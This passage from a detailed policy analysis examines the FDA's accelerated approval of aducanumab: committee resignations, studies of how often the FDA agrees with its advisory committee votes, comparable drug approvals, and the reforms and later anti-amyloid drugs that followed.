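The FDA said it did not comment on matters concerning individual committee members. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg News that the agency had considered the committee's input, the overall evidence and "the dire situation of patients" with few treatment options, and concluded that accelerated approval was appropriate. On the day of the approval, before most of the criticism, Patrizia Cavazzoni had said that the FDA followed its "usual course of action" for data that were not straightforward. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo neurologist among 2 FDA panel members who resigned over Alzheimer's drug* included her statement with the news of Knopman's resignation.

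Courtney Rhodes, another spokeswoman, gave CNN a fuller answer, saying that the FDA valued the members' input and had taken it into account. After the committee told the agency that the clinical benefit was uncertain, she said, the FDA "considered the application further" and determined that the drug reduced plaque. This is a fair reply to the charge that the agency ignored the vote. But Perlmutter and Kesselheim had objected that the FDA considered the application further without them, and neither spokeswoman explained why.

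### Resigning as a protest

Kesselheim told Healthline that he had resigned to "shine a light on the process". He hoped the FDA would reform how it used committees, and said he would be happy to serve again if members could be confident that their voices made a difference. Before returning, he would want to know how the agency set up its meetings, chose the questions and used the answers.

This strategy has some merit. An agency faces few consequences for overruling a committee if the members complain but return for the next meeting, as Kesselheim had after eteplirsen. Resignations attract attention that a critical journal article may not, and officials who have seen three members leave over one decision may think harder before repeating it. It is difficult to know whether any have, since they would have little reason to admit acting out of fear of bad publicity.

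The week after the approval, Senator Joe Manchin cited the resignations and quoted Kesselheim's letter in his *Letter to White House Regarding FDA*. He used them to question Woodcock's leadership of the agency, which was not what Kesselheim had been asking for. The House committees came closer to what Kesselheim wanted in their 1 September letter to Woodcock. They quoted both Kesselheim and Knopman, then asked whether the FDA had considered putting accelerated approval to the advisory committee, who had decided against it and why.

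Healthline partly attributed the congressional inquiry to the resignations, which is plausible, but the House committees also relied heavily on press reports about private contacts between Biogen and the FDA. On 9 July, ten days after STAT published a long report on those contacts, Woodcock asked the inspector general to investigate them. Her request did not cover the treatment of the advisory committee. The resignations may have added to the pressure on her, but STAT's report is the more obvious cause of the request.

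The argument against resigning is that it removes the members most willing to object. An agency that wanted a more agreeable committee might welcome their departure. Alexander, Kryscio and Ovbiagele showed that a member could publicly condemn the decision and stay on the committee to vote on the next drug.

The three gave up fewer votes than this suggests. Perlmutter's and Knopman's terms were due to end in January 2022, so they left about seven months early. Kesselheim gave up more, because he would still have been a member on 30 March 2022, when the committee considered an experimental drug for the nerve disease ALS, and at its second meeting on that drug later in the year.

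Staying on the committee did not guarantee a vote either. By March 2022 the FDA had appointed four new members, two of them neurologists, bringing the committee back to nine, according to the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Roster*. Only five of the nine are on the FDA's *Meeting Roster* (2022) for the ALS drug, alongside five temporary voters. That roster does not include Kryscio, Mielke or Ovbiagele, who had all stayed on after the aducanumab approval. Alexander and Jones were the only voters who had also voted on aducanumab, and Pink Sheet's *For Amylyx AMX0035 Panel Review, US FDA Relied Heavily on Temporary Voting Members* noted the small overlap between the two panels. Kesselheim's resignation can explain at most one of the absences.

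The resignations explain even less about later panels. All three members' terms would have ended before the committee met on lecanemab in June 2023 unless the FDA had extended them, as it had once done for Perlmutter. The FDA listed six vacancies on the committee in September 2026, but almost five years earlier it had filled the three seats left by the resignations.

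## How often the FDA departs from committee votes

The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. In studies comparing its decisions with committee votes since 2001, the rate of agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, depending on the period and the method. When the two disagreed, the FDA was mostly stricter than its advisers in one large study, while in another it more often approved drugs they had voted against, as it did with aducanumab. Most of this difference between the studies disappears when the decisions are followed for the same length of time.

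### Four counts of agreement

*FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, by Ma, Singh and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey, is the earliest of the main counts. It covers 63 meetings from 2001 to 2010 at which members voted for or against approving a new drug. The FDA did not approve six of the 49 drugs that a majority supported, and it approved two of the 14 others, so it departed from the advice eight times, or in 13% of cases. The count excludes another 70 meetings on new drugs at which members voted only on other questions. The aducanumab meeting would have been excluded too, because its four votes were on evidence.

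*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 committee votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. It counted a departure when the FDA's action within a year differed from the committee's recommendation. The FDA departed from the recommendation in 83 cases (22%). Of the 376 votes, 271 concerned new products, 78 new uses of existing products, and 27 safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product (Brennan, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 2019). Zhang told BioWorld (*FDA to advisory committees*, 2019) that she had often heard a figure of "more than 90%" for agreement.

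Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author, had resigned over aducanumab. The team could compare 298 votes with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022, and the two agreed in 262 cases (88%). They used a committee's direct vote on approval if there was one, and otherwise its votes on safety or effectiveness. They counted a vote as favourable if members supported any use of the drug.

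The fourth count is by 3D Communications, a firm that helps companies prepare for committee meetings. *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* (Gingery, 2023) reports that the firm compared 133 votes on drugs, biologics and devices from 2017 to 2022 with the FDA's first decision after each meeting. The decision matched the vote in 86% of cases. The FDA turned down 12 products that a committee had supported and approved six that a committee had opposed. The firm has a commercial interest in committee votes seeming important, but its result is close to those of the academic studies.

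### Stricter or more lenient

Zhang and colleagues found 83 departures, of which 62 were stricter than the committee's advice and 21 were more lenient. They concluded that the FDA tended to be more conservative than its advisers. Daval and colleagues found 25 departures on new drugs, and in 20 of them the FDA approved a drug after an unfavourable vote.

The share of departures in each direction is a poor guide to how the FDA treats a given vote, because committees vote yes much more often than no. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) gave the rates for the earlier study. The FDA was stricter than the committee after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, which is not a large difference. Those rates imply that about 266 of the 376 votes were favourable and 110 unfavourable. If the FDA had departed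 from both at the same rate, 71% of its departures would still have been stricter than the committee, compared with the actual 75%.

In the McKinsey figures, six of the eight departures (also 75%) were stricter than the advice, although the FDA was slightly more likely to depart from an unfavourable vote than from a favourable one.

| Votes | FDA action counted up to | Stricter, after a favourable vote | More lenient, after an unfavourable vote | Share of departures that were stricter |
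|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 2001–2010 | No limit given | 6 of 49 (12%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 75% |
| Drugs, devices and safety actions, 2008–2015 | One year after the vote | 62 of about 266 (23%) | 21 of about 110 (19%) | 75% |
| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | 22 of 149 (15%) | 8 of 66 (12%) | 73% |
| New drugs, 2010–2021 | 30 November 2022 | 5 of 147 (3%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20% |
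| Drugs, biologics and devices, 2017–2022 | First decision after the meeting | 12 | 6 | 67% |

The two rows for 2010–2021 come from the same study and cover almost the same votes. When Daval and colleagues compared each vote with the FDA's position one year later, they found nearly the same pattern as Zhang and colleagues had, with the FDA stricter than the committee in almost three-quarters of departures. By November 2022 the pattern had reversed. A company whose drug the FDA turns down can collect more data and apply again, whereas the FDA seldom withdraws an approval. The longer researchers wait, the more of the refused drugs will have reached the market, whatever the committee's vote. Refusals after a favourable vote then drop out of the count, and approvals after an unfavourable vote enter it. Brennan reported a similar change among products in the earlier study, where 29 of the 48 new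 products the FDA had held back against a committee's advice later won approval.

At least 12 of the 20 approvals after an unfavourable vote came more than a year after the vote. Some of the companies had probably produced better evidence by then, and Daval and colleagues acknowledged that such an approval doesn't necessarily overrule the committee. But the FDA usually approved the drug without asking the advisers about the new data. It held a second vote on eight new drugs and approved all of them. For six of the eight, the committee first voted against the drug and then for it, though the FDA may have sought second votes mainly when the new evidence was good.

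*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, interprets these findings to mean that the FDA avoids reconvening committees because it wants to protect its reputation. Daval and colleagues showed that the agency rarely reconvenes them, but a count of meetings and approvals can't show why.

The one-year figures are more useful for comparison with aducanumab because the FDA approved it seven months after the vote. About one in eight new drugs that received an unfavourable vote won approval within a year.

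### Safety votes and other differences in method

The 19% rate of lenient departures in the earlier study is also a misleading guide to drug approvals. Twelve of the 21 cases were failures to take a safety step that a committee had recommended. Only nine were approvals of a new product or a new use, compared with 61 refusals or delays after a favourable vote. Committees must have voted against approval between about 84 and 98 times, depending on how the safety votes split. The FDA therefore approved about 10% of the products or uses that a committee had opposed, and refused or delayed nearly a quarter of those that a committee had supported. Zhang and colleagues were right that the FDA was more cautious than its committees about approvals, at least in the first year.

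The FDA departed from 13 of the 27 safety votes in that study. Zhang suggested, according to BioWorld, that the agency tends to avoid new actions of any kind, perhaps to preserve its credibility. Unlike a committee, it can also ask a company for more information and decide later. Daval and colleagues found only three departures in 26 safety votes. They counted FDA actions through November 2022 and excluded devices, so the agency may often have followed safety advice slowly rather than rejected it.

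Researchers also differ in how they treat tied votes. Daval and colleagues left out five ties, four of which ended in approval. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, counted every tie as a disagreement, whatever the FDA did next. They still found that the FDA agreed with the committee within a year of 75 of 88 drug meetings (85%).

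These differences make it hard to tell whether the FDA has become more likely to follow its advisers. Gingery described disagreement as increasingly rare, because the 86% agreement in the 3D Communications study was higher than the 78% for 2008 to 2015. Part of the increase arises because 3D Communications did not count safety votes. Without them, agreement in the earlier period was 80%. Daval and colleagues applied one method to all of 2010 to 2021 and described the rate as consistent over time. Their lowest figure was 73%, in 2014. They also cited an older study, which found that the FDA departed from 28% of votes on new drugs between 1997 and 2006. That is more than twice the McKinsey rate for a partly overlapping period.

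High agreement between the FDA and its committees doesn't show that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues pointed out that advisers may persuade the FDA or may only predict what it would have done anyway. The agency might also organize a meeting to get the answer it wants. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the FDA would have done without the meeting, which is rarely on record. Aducanumab is unusual because the Office of Neuroscience had made its preference public before the meeting, and the committee voted the other way.

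### How few new drugs go to a committee

The rates of agreement apply only to the products that the FDA chose to take to a committee. Ma and colleagues found that committees had reviewed 33% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2005, and 41% of those it approved between 2006 and 2010. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes research by Daval and others in the journal Health Affairs, which covered 482 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Committees had reviewed 114 of them, or 24%, and the yearly share fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

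The number of meetings fell too, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021, according to the later study by Daval and colleagues. Meetings with a vote on a new drug's approval fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The researchers suggested that the FDA may have become more selective because meetings take so much preparation, or may be relying more on its own reviewers and on experts from industry. They doubted that the pandemic's disruption of the agency's work explained much of the decline, because the FDA could easily hold meetings online.

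The FDA's choice of which cases to bring to a committee could affect how often it agrees with the votes. Agreement should fall if the FDA stopped holding meetings on easy cases, and rise if it avoided meetings where it expected unwelcome advice. The rate of agreement stayed fairly steady while the number of meetings fell by more than half, so there is no clear sign of either effect, although the two could have cancelled out.

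Ma and colleagues also considered whether the FDA mostly sent committees drugs it was sure to approve or sure to reject. They thought this unlikely because committees supported 78% of the drugs they voted on, about the same as the share of all applications that the FDA approved. But committees could see the usual mix of good and bad drugs and still get the ones that were hardest to judge. The rate at which the FDA agreed with committees may therefore not hold for the drugs it never sent them.

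The Health Affairs researchers found that ten of the 114 approved drugs, or 9%, had won approval after an unfavourable vote. This is compatible with the 33% in the table, which is the share of drugs with an unfavourable vote that the FDA eventually approved. A committee member who has just voted no would want to know the 33% figure.

The number of such approvals also differs, with ten in one study and 20 in the other. The larger count includes new versions and combinations of older medicines, such as a form of the painkiller hydrocodone. Even the list of ten depends on judgement. Craven's version of it includes flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women that the FDA approved in 2015. In the later study, Daval and colleagues recorded that the committee voted against flibanserin at its first meeting and for it at its second, so the approval followed the most recent advice.

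### Aducanumab among the departures

Aducanumab is one of the ten. Of all 482 new drug approvals, including those without a committee meeting, about one in 50 followed an unfavourable vote, at a median of one a year. The 3D Communications study included six such approvals of drugs or devices in six years. In that period the FDA departed from the neurology committee's advice in only one of five decisions, the approval of aducanumab.

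The margin of the aducanumab vote made the FDA's departure more unusual, because no committee member had voted yes on whether EMERGE could serve as primary evidence for the drug. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when the members were divided. A divided vote gives the FDA some expert support whichever way it decides. Joseph Ross, the senior researcher, told MedCity News that division among members was the only variable that predicted departures, although the published summary also mentions safety votes. Media coverage, the statements of public speakers and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference.

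The approval was also fast for a drug with so little support, coming 213 days after the committee met. In the McKinsey data, the median wait from meeting to approval was 140 days for drugs that at least two-thirds of members supported, and 699 days for drugs that no more than a third supported. Daval and colleagues found a median of 700 days after an unfavourable vote, and three-quarters of those approvals took longer than 295 days. In the slower cases, companies had time to run another trial or answer the committee's objections with new data. Biogen had supplied further analyses, but no new trial.

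BioWorld reported that Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between unmet need and the FDA's departures from committee votes. They measured unmet need by whether a product was for a rare disease or had used one of the FDA's special programmes. The 3D Communications figures suggest a possible link, because the FDA more often overruled committees that opposed applications with priority review, a faster process for drugs that may significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Committees opposed 21% of priority applications and 48% of standard ones, and the FDA approved 4% of all applications in each group against a committee's advice. It therefore approved about one in five of the priority applications that a committee had opposed, and one in twelve of the standard ones. There were only six such approvals in total, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

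Aducanumab appears to be missing from one of the studies that should have included it. Chaudhry and colleagues compared the votes of permanent and temporary committee members at 88 meetings, where temporary members made up half the voters. They listed no case in which majorities of both groups opposed a new drug and the FDA approved it within a year, although this happened with aducanumab. The likely reason is that the researchers excluded four meetings whose voting questions offered more than two answers, and the FDA had let the aducanumab committee vote "uncertain".

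In the same study, most permanent members opposed a new drug or use that the FDA went on to approve at seven meetings, while the overall recommendation of the temporary members, whom the FDA had invited, matched its decision. The reverse happened once. The agency may have chosen specialists who understood the disease better, or people more sympathetic to the product, but the researchers could not tell which. Neither explanation accounts for the aducanumab decision, because the temporary members were as unconvinced as the permanent ones.

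Whether the aducanumab approval was a departure depends on how one reads the vote. The committee did not vote on approval, and the FDA eventually accepted that the trials had not established a clinical benefit. Researchers have to reduce each meeting to a single yes or no, which Zhang told Brennan loses some of the discussion's nuance. Craven's list and the 3D Communications study both include aducanumab as an approval against advice. That seems reasonable, because the committee had rejected the main evidence in the only application it was considering, but the classification doesn't show that the legal basis for approval changed.

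### Eteplirsen

Eteplirsen, the muscular dystrophy drug, is the closest precedent. The same neurology committee voted against it in April 2016, and in September the FDA approved it on a surrogate endpoint. Sources disagree about the vote on accelerated approval. The main text of HHS OIG's review gives it as 8 to 6, but only 13 people voted. According to an endnote, the official tally was 8 to 5 against, and one member who had voted no said he had pressed the wrong button. Changing his vote makes it 7 to 6, the figure in the FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) and in Brennan's same-day report, *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* (2016). The vote against traditional approval was 7 to 3, with three abstentions.

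Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle from damage. Sarepta designed eteplirsen to help them make a shortened form of it. In the last results before the decision, from 12 patients, dystrophin rose by an average of about 0.3% of the normal level. Janet Woodcock, who then headed the FDA's drug centre and would be acting commissioner when the agency approved aducanumab, judged this increase reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Ellis Unger, the head of the office reviewing the drug, disagreed and appealed to the commissioner, who let her decision stand. Unger wrote that, to his knowledge, this could be the first time a centre director had overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug works.

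The results from those 12 patients arrived after the committee had met. As with aducanumab, the FDA relied partly on evidence that its advisers had not seen, and it did not reconvene them. The agency's internal dispute board encouraged the commissioner to review the science thoroughly himself or to ask a panel of experts whether the rise in dystrophin was enough.

The FDA had at least asked the eteplirsen committee about the surrogate endpoint, but the answer was less informative than it could have been. An unnamed member of the review team told the dispute board that the surrogate "was not discussed in any genuine scientific way". Woodcock thought the questions were confusing and poorly worded. She had also asked for a longer public hearing than usual. Six members supported accelerated approval, including the consumer representative and the two patient representatives, and HHS OIG noted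 that those in favour largely cited the patients' testimony.

A vote on plaque in November 2020 might have had similar problems if the FDA had added the question to a meeting about clinical benefit. But the committee could separate the two issues. When it considered Vyndaqel, Pfizer's drug for a rare inherited nerve disease, it voted that the evidence was substantial for the surrogate endpoints but not for the clinical ones, according to Citeline's *Pfizer's Vyndaqel Splits Advisory Committee; Now It Must Move FDA*.

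### Selinexor and volanesorsen

Selinexor (Xpovio), a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, shows how an approval against advice can be easier to defend. Healio's *FDA advisory committee calls for more data on selinexor* (2019) reports that the FDA's cancer drug committee voted 8 to 5 in February 2019 to delay a decision until a larger trial had finished. The FDA granted accelerated approval on 3 July. By then Karyopharm, the drug's maker, had submitted some data from the unfinished trial, and the agency approved a narrower use than the committee had considered, according to Pink Sheet's *Karyopharm Selinexor Approval Likely Awaits BOSTON Trial*.

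The FDA responded to the committee's two main concerns, the shortage of data and the balance of benefit and risk, but did not follow its advice to wait. Outsiders could not easily judge this response because the early trial data were confidential. One committee member told MedCity News that the FDA should have waited until the data were public. Vinay Prasad, then an academic and later one of the agency's most senior officials, objected to the drug's toxicity, citing an 8.9% rate of fatal side effects that investigators had attributed to the drug.

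Selinexor's committee had no objection in principle to approving the drug once results from the larger trial were available, and that trial was already under way. By contrast, Biogen had stopped both of its large aducanumab trials early and had not yet designed another when the FDA approved the drug.

The FDA has also refused drugs that a committee supported. In 2018 its endocrinology committee voted 12 to 8 in favour of volanesorsen, a treatment for a rare inherited disorder of blood fats. Volanesorsen was one of only five new drugs in the study by Daval and colleagues that received a favourable vote but had not been approved by November 2022. Because eight members voted against it, the FDA had substantial support among its advisers for rejecting the drug. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* links to its coverage of the later rejection of an Alnylam drug as an example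 of the agency giving more weight to members' reasons than to the vote total.

Refusals like this usually get less attention than approvals, as Brennan noted. A company can keep working on a drug the FDA has refused, and patients who might have benefited are hard to identify. When the FDA approves a drug against advice, doctors have to decide at once whether to prescribe it. The public argument is therefore mostly about approvals, although refusals and delays are more common departures in the first year.

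### The inspector general's sample

Unlike the vote studies, HHS OIG's review examined the FDA's files on 24 drugs to see whether other drugs had raised the same concerns as aducanumab. The 24 came from a list of 278 drugs that the FDA's drug centre had approved through the accelerated pathway since 1992. The reviewers picked ten that interviewees had identified as concerning, then drew 14 at random from the other 268. Half of the random group were cancer drugs.

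All three drugs that HHS OIG singled out (aducanumab, eteplirsen and hydroxyprogesterone caproate) were among the ten it had picked deliberately, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often accelerated approval raises concerns. The 14 drugs picked at random are a better guide, and none of them raised such concerns. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if 19% of the other approvals had similar problems, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 14.

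Aducanumab was the only drug that raised concern in all three areas HHS OIG examined. For both aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA relied on analyses outside the company's original plan after the planned evidence fell short. The FDA's own reviewers, an advisory committee or both had serious doubts about each of the three drugs. Only aducanumab raised a concern about missing meeting records. Its file documented five meetings with Biogen between July 2019 and July 2020, but congressional investigators, who had access to more documents, counted at least 40. HHS OIG could not tell whether the other files were equally incomplete, because nobody had investigated those drugs as closely. It did not judge whether any of the approvals was right.

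Advisory committees had considered ten of the 24 applications that HHS OIG reviewed, and supported seven. The other three were for aducanumab, eteplirsen and mafenide acetate, a treatment for bacterial infection that the FDA approved in 1998. The review's table lists mafenide acetate as a drug whose committee did not support approval, but HHS OIG did not include it among its concerns or explain why it was left out.

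Hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to reduce the risk of preterm birth, was one of the seven that a committee had supported, so its approval was not a departure from the committee's vote. It stood out because FDA reviewers had doubted both the surrogate endpoint and the single trial behind it. The agency approved it only after three rounds of review, when its statistician agreed to leave most of the remaining concerns to a later trial. That trial failed to show a benefit. A committee then voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug, and a second voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal in 2022.

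Eteplirsen's approval had the widest effect on later decisions. Between 2019 and 2021, the FDA approved three more drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy based on similarly small effects on the same surrogate endpoint, without taking any of them to an advisory committee. One FDA reviewer found no clear evidence that the effect of the drug under review was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but felt bound by the agency's earlier approvals, including eteplirsen's.

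## The drug and the FDA's committees after the approval, 2021 to 2026

Biogen stopped selling aducanumab in 2024 without finishing another large trial, so no trial has settled whether the drug slows Alzheimer's disease. Two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, have slowed decline more than placebo in large trials. Their results make the FDA's reliance on plaque reduction look more reasonable than it did in 2021, but they don't resolve the conflict between the EMERGE and ENGAGE results, which was the committee's main concern.

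The FDA at first approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease without specifying a disease stage, although both large trials had enrolled only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. On 8 July 2021, a month after the approval, the agency narrowed the label to recommend starting treatment at those stages. The committee might have caught the problem sooner if it had met a second time, since members had already discussed in November 2020 which patients would benefit.

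The FDA was relying on a confirmatory trial to establish whether aducanumab worked. Biogen designed it as a randomized comparison with placebo, with the CDR-SB as the main outcome. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, which left the drug's benefit unconfirmed. Medicare had restricted coverage in 2022 to patients in certain clinical trials, as HHS OIG noted, and few people had taken the drug. Biogen said it wanted to concentrate on lecanemab, which it had developed with Eisai, and that the decision was unrelated to aducanumab's safety or effectiveness.

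### Lecanemab, donanemab and the Cochrane review

Eisai's large trial of lecanemab enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. The company reported in late 2022 that, over 18 months, those on the drug declined 0.45 points (27%) less on the CDR-SB than those on placebo. In 2023 Eli Lilly reported a difference of about 0.7 points (29%) in a trial of donanemab with 1,736 people. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because it reduced plaque, and converted this to traditional approval later that year based on the large trial. It gave donanemab traditional approval in 2024.

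Defenders of the aducanumab decision can fairly cite both trials. The FDA argued in 2021 that earlier antibodies failed because they removed too little plaque, and two drugs that removed a lot of it then succeeded. EMERGE's difference of 0.39 points also looks more believable next to lecanemab's 0.45. However, Roche's antibody gantenerumab removed plaque but did not significantly slow decline in two large trials reported in November 2022. It cleared less plaque than Roche expected, and the small differences in both trials favoured the drug, so its failure is compatible with the FDA's argument but adds little support to it.

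A review published in April 2026 by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, was much less favourable. The reviewers combined 17 studies with 20,342 participants, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer's drugs 'probably' not effective*. They called the effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial". Xtalks reported that the benefit in daily function was "small at best" and listed aducanumab among the seven antibodies in the review. Cochrane said in an announcement that the drugs removed amyloid but that this brought no meaningful benefit, and that further trials of amyloid removal were unlikely to provide clear benefit.

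Critics objected to the choice of trials. Fifteen of the 17 tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). This seriously weakens the review's broader conclusion. One of the seven antibodies, solanezumab, removes hardly any plaque, so an average that includes its results is weak evidence of whether removing plaque helps. The dispute resembles the one in 2021 over what the failures of earlier antibodies meant for aducanumab.

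The Alzheimer's Association, which had supported aducanumab's approval, also called the range of studies too broad. Its representative, Maria Carrillo, told HealthDay that data from the association's registry of treated patients showed effectiveness and safety similar to those in the trials. A registry is useful for tracking side effects, but without a randomized placebo group it provides weak evidence that a drug slows a disease whose course varies widely between patients.

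The reviewers' claim that the benefit is small is better supported. Even commentators who defended the newer drugs conceded that the effects are small, epocrates reported. Lecanemab's average benefit was 0.45 points on the CDR-SB, slightly less than the scale's smallest step of half a point. Some patients may benefit more than the average and others not at all, and a small delay in decline may still matter to a family. But patients have to weigh any benefit against the infusions, the scans and the risk of brain swelling or bleeding, which usually causes no symptoms but is occasionally serious.

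### Judging the 2021 decision by later results

The success of lecanemab and donanemab is only indirect evidence about aducanumab, because the three antibodies bind to different forms of amyloid and differ in how quickly they clear it and how often they cause side effects. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, compared with 35% of those on high-dose aducanumab in EMERGE. The FDA would not approve a new antibody merely because a similar one had worked, since similar antibodies can fail, as gantenerumab did in its phase 3 trials.

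Still, the later trials should change anyone's estimate of the odds. In the earlier example, one candidate drug in ten worked, and about three in ten drugs with one successful and one failed trial were effective. Suppose instead that someone concludes from the lecanemab and donanemab trials that half of all plaque-clearing antibodies work. Of 1,000 such drugs, about 90 of the 500 that work would succeed in one trial and fail in the other, as would about 24 of the 500 that don't. Nearly eight in ten drugs with split results would then be effective.

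Both calculations use the same conflicting trials and differ only in their starting odds. Someone could reasonably believe today that aducanumab probably slowed decline a little, and also that the committee was right in November 2020, when no drug of this kind had succeeded in a large trial without a matching failure. The committee had to judge whether EMERGE could serve as primary evidence despite ENGAGE. Lecanemab's trial does not explain why ENGAGE failed, and neither Biogen nor the FDA has tested the dosing explanation in a new trial.

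The FDA's judgement about plaque has held up better. It was a prediction based partly on mid-stage trials of lecanemab and donanemab, and the large trials of both drugs bore it out, at least for a small benefit. The agency's pharmacologists deserve credit for this, but it does not show that the evidence was strong enough in 2021, because a prediction made on poor grounds can still come true. On present evidence, the FDA was probably right about plaque and the committee was right about aducanumab's trials.

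In 2021 the FDA said that patients could not wait years for more evidence, but lecanemab reached the market 19 months after aducanumab, supported by a completed large trial. Nobody could have been sure in June 2021 that this would happen. Perlmutter and others had warned that approving aducanumab would set back trials of better drugs. There is little sign that it did, but the warning was not properly tested, because Eisai had already finished enrolling patients for its lecanemab trial and very few people took aducanumab.

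### New rules after aducanumab

Congress and the inspector general responded mainly by trying to improve decisions inside the FDA. In December 2022 the House committees recommended a protocol for joint briefing documents, proper records of the FDA's substantive contacts with companies, and updated guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. The FDA's own inquiry staff had already wanted to reserve joint documents for cases where the agency's reviewers agreed. A clear rule on joint documents would have helped in 2020, because either the statisticians would have had to agree to the format or the Office of Neuroscience would have had to write its own paper.

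On 29 December 2022, the day the House committees released their report, President Biden signed a law that strengthened the FDA's powers over confirmatory trials. It also required the agency to set up an accelerated approval council within a year, to make its use of the pathway consistent. The council consists of the directors of seven FDA centres and offices and at least three directors of review divisions or offices. It must meet at least three times a year and publish an annual report. HHS OIG found that the council met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report, which mentioned policy discussions but gave no details.

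The law did not say when the council must look at a particular drug. In January 2025, HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define the circumstances and suggested three, all of which would have applied to aducanumab: when the agency's reviewers disagree, when an advisory committee raises significant concerns, and when a company relies on analyses outside its original plan.

The FDA rejected this recommendation, saying that asking leaders of other centres to evaluate an application would waste scarce resources. It also worried that council members who had advised on a drug might be legally ineligible to decide a company's appeal against its proposed withdrawal. The Commissioner can ask a centre director to decide such an appeal, as had recently happened with the cancer drug Pepaxto, but only one who has not taken part in the proposed withdrawal. The FDA was willing to have the leaders of the centre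 reviewing the drug advise on certain applications instead.

HHS OIG replied that the burden was unlikely to be excessive, because it had found only three such drugs in its sample, and that the FDA could call on a subset of the council. This answers the point about resources. It also partly answers the legal one, because the FDA could leave out at least one director who might later hear an appeal. The FDA's alternative would have added little for aducanumab, because the drug centre's leaders were already involved and supported approval.

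The council probably wouldn't have stopped the approval, though. The heads of the drug, biologics and oncology centres all attended the April 2021 briefing on aducanumab, and all three favoured accelerated approval. The FDA describes the council as senior leaders from those same centres. Most members of a separate policy council had wanted another trial, but that council never considered the plaque argument. A formal review might have documented the reasons better, but many of the same people would probably have conducted it.

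The FDA accepted HHS OIG's other recommendation, on documenting meetings with companies, but said it had already done enough by updating its procedures. OIG staff had identified 152 meetings across the 24 drugs in the sample. The files contained full minutes for half of them, summaries for about a quarter, and only mentions of the rest.

None of these changes requires the FDA to consult an advisory committee again if it switches to a different legal basis for approval, as it did with aducanumab. The agency could have adopted such a rule itself, perhaps with an exception for urgent cases.

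### Four later drugs before the neurology panel

Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA brought the neurology committee lecanemab, donanemab and two drugs for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. It asked more direct questions about them than it had about aducanumab.

| Drug and meeting | What the FDA asked | Vote | What the FDA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relyvrio, March 2022 | Do one trial and its extension establish that the drug works in ALS? | 4 yes, 6 no | Extended its review |
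| Relyvrio, September 2022 | With the new information, is the evidence sufficient for approval? | 7 yes, 2 no | Traditional approval, September 2022 |
| Tofersen, March 2023 | Do the clinical data provide convincing evidence that the drug works in an inherited form of ALS? | 3 yes, 5 no, 1 abstention | No traditional approval |
| Tofersen, March 2023 | Is the fall in a blood marker of nerve damage reasonably likely to predict benefit? | 9 yes, 0 no | Accelerated approval, April 2023 |
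| Lecanemab, June 2023 | Does the large trial verify a clinical benefit? | 6 yes, 0 no | Traditional approval, July 2023 |
| Donanemab, June 2024 | Is the drug effective in patients like those in the trials? | 11 yes, 0 no | Traditional approval, July 2024 |
| Donanemab, June 2024 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks in those patients? | 11 yes, 0 no | Traditional approval, July 2024 |

Relyvrio is the clearest example of the FDA calling a panel back after a negative vote, which it had not done with aducanumab. The drug's maker, Amylyx, had one positive trial with 137 patients and a larger one under way. After the first vote went against the drug, Amylyx submitted more analyses, and the FDA extended its review and scheduled a second meeting. There Billy Dunn, still head of the Office of Neuroscience, asked whether the company would withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed, and an Amylyx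 executive said it would. Several members then supported approval, and the FDA granted it three weeks later.

The larger trial, with 664 patients, found no benefit in March 2024, and Amylyx withdrew Relyvrio the next month. The result supported the panel's first vote over its second. A second meeting on aducanumab might therefore have given the FDA its advisers' support without making the decision any sounder. At Relyvrio's second meeting, though, the members had at least seen the new analyses and knew what they were accepting. The FDA also obtained a public promise, which proved useful because Relyvrio had traditional approval and the agency could not have used its faster procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals.

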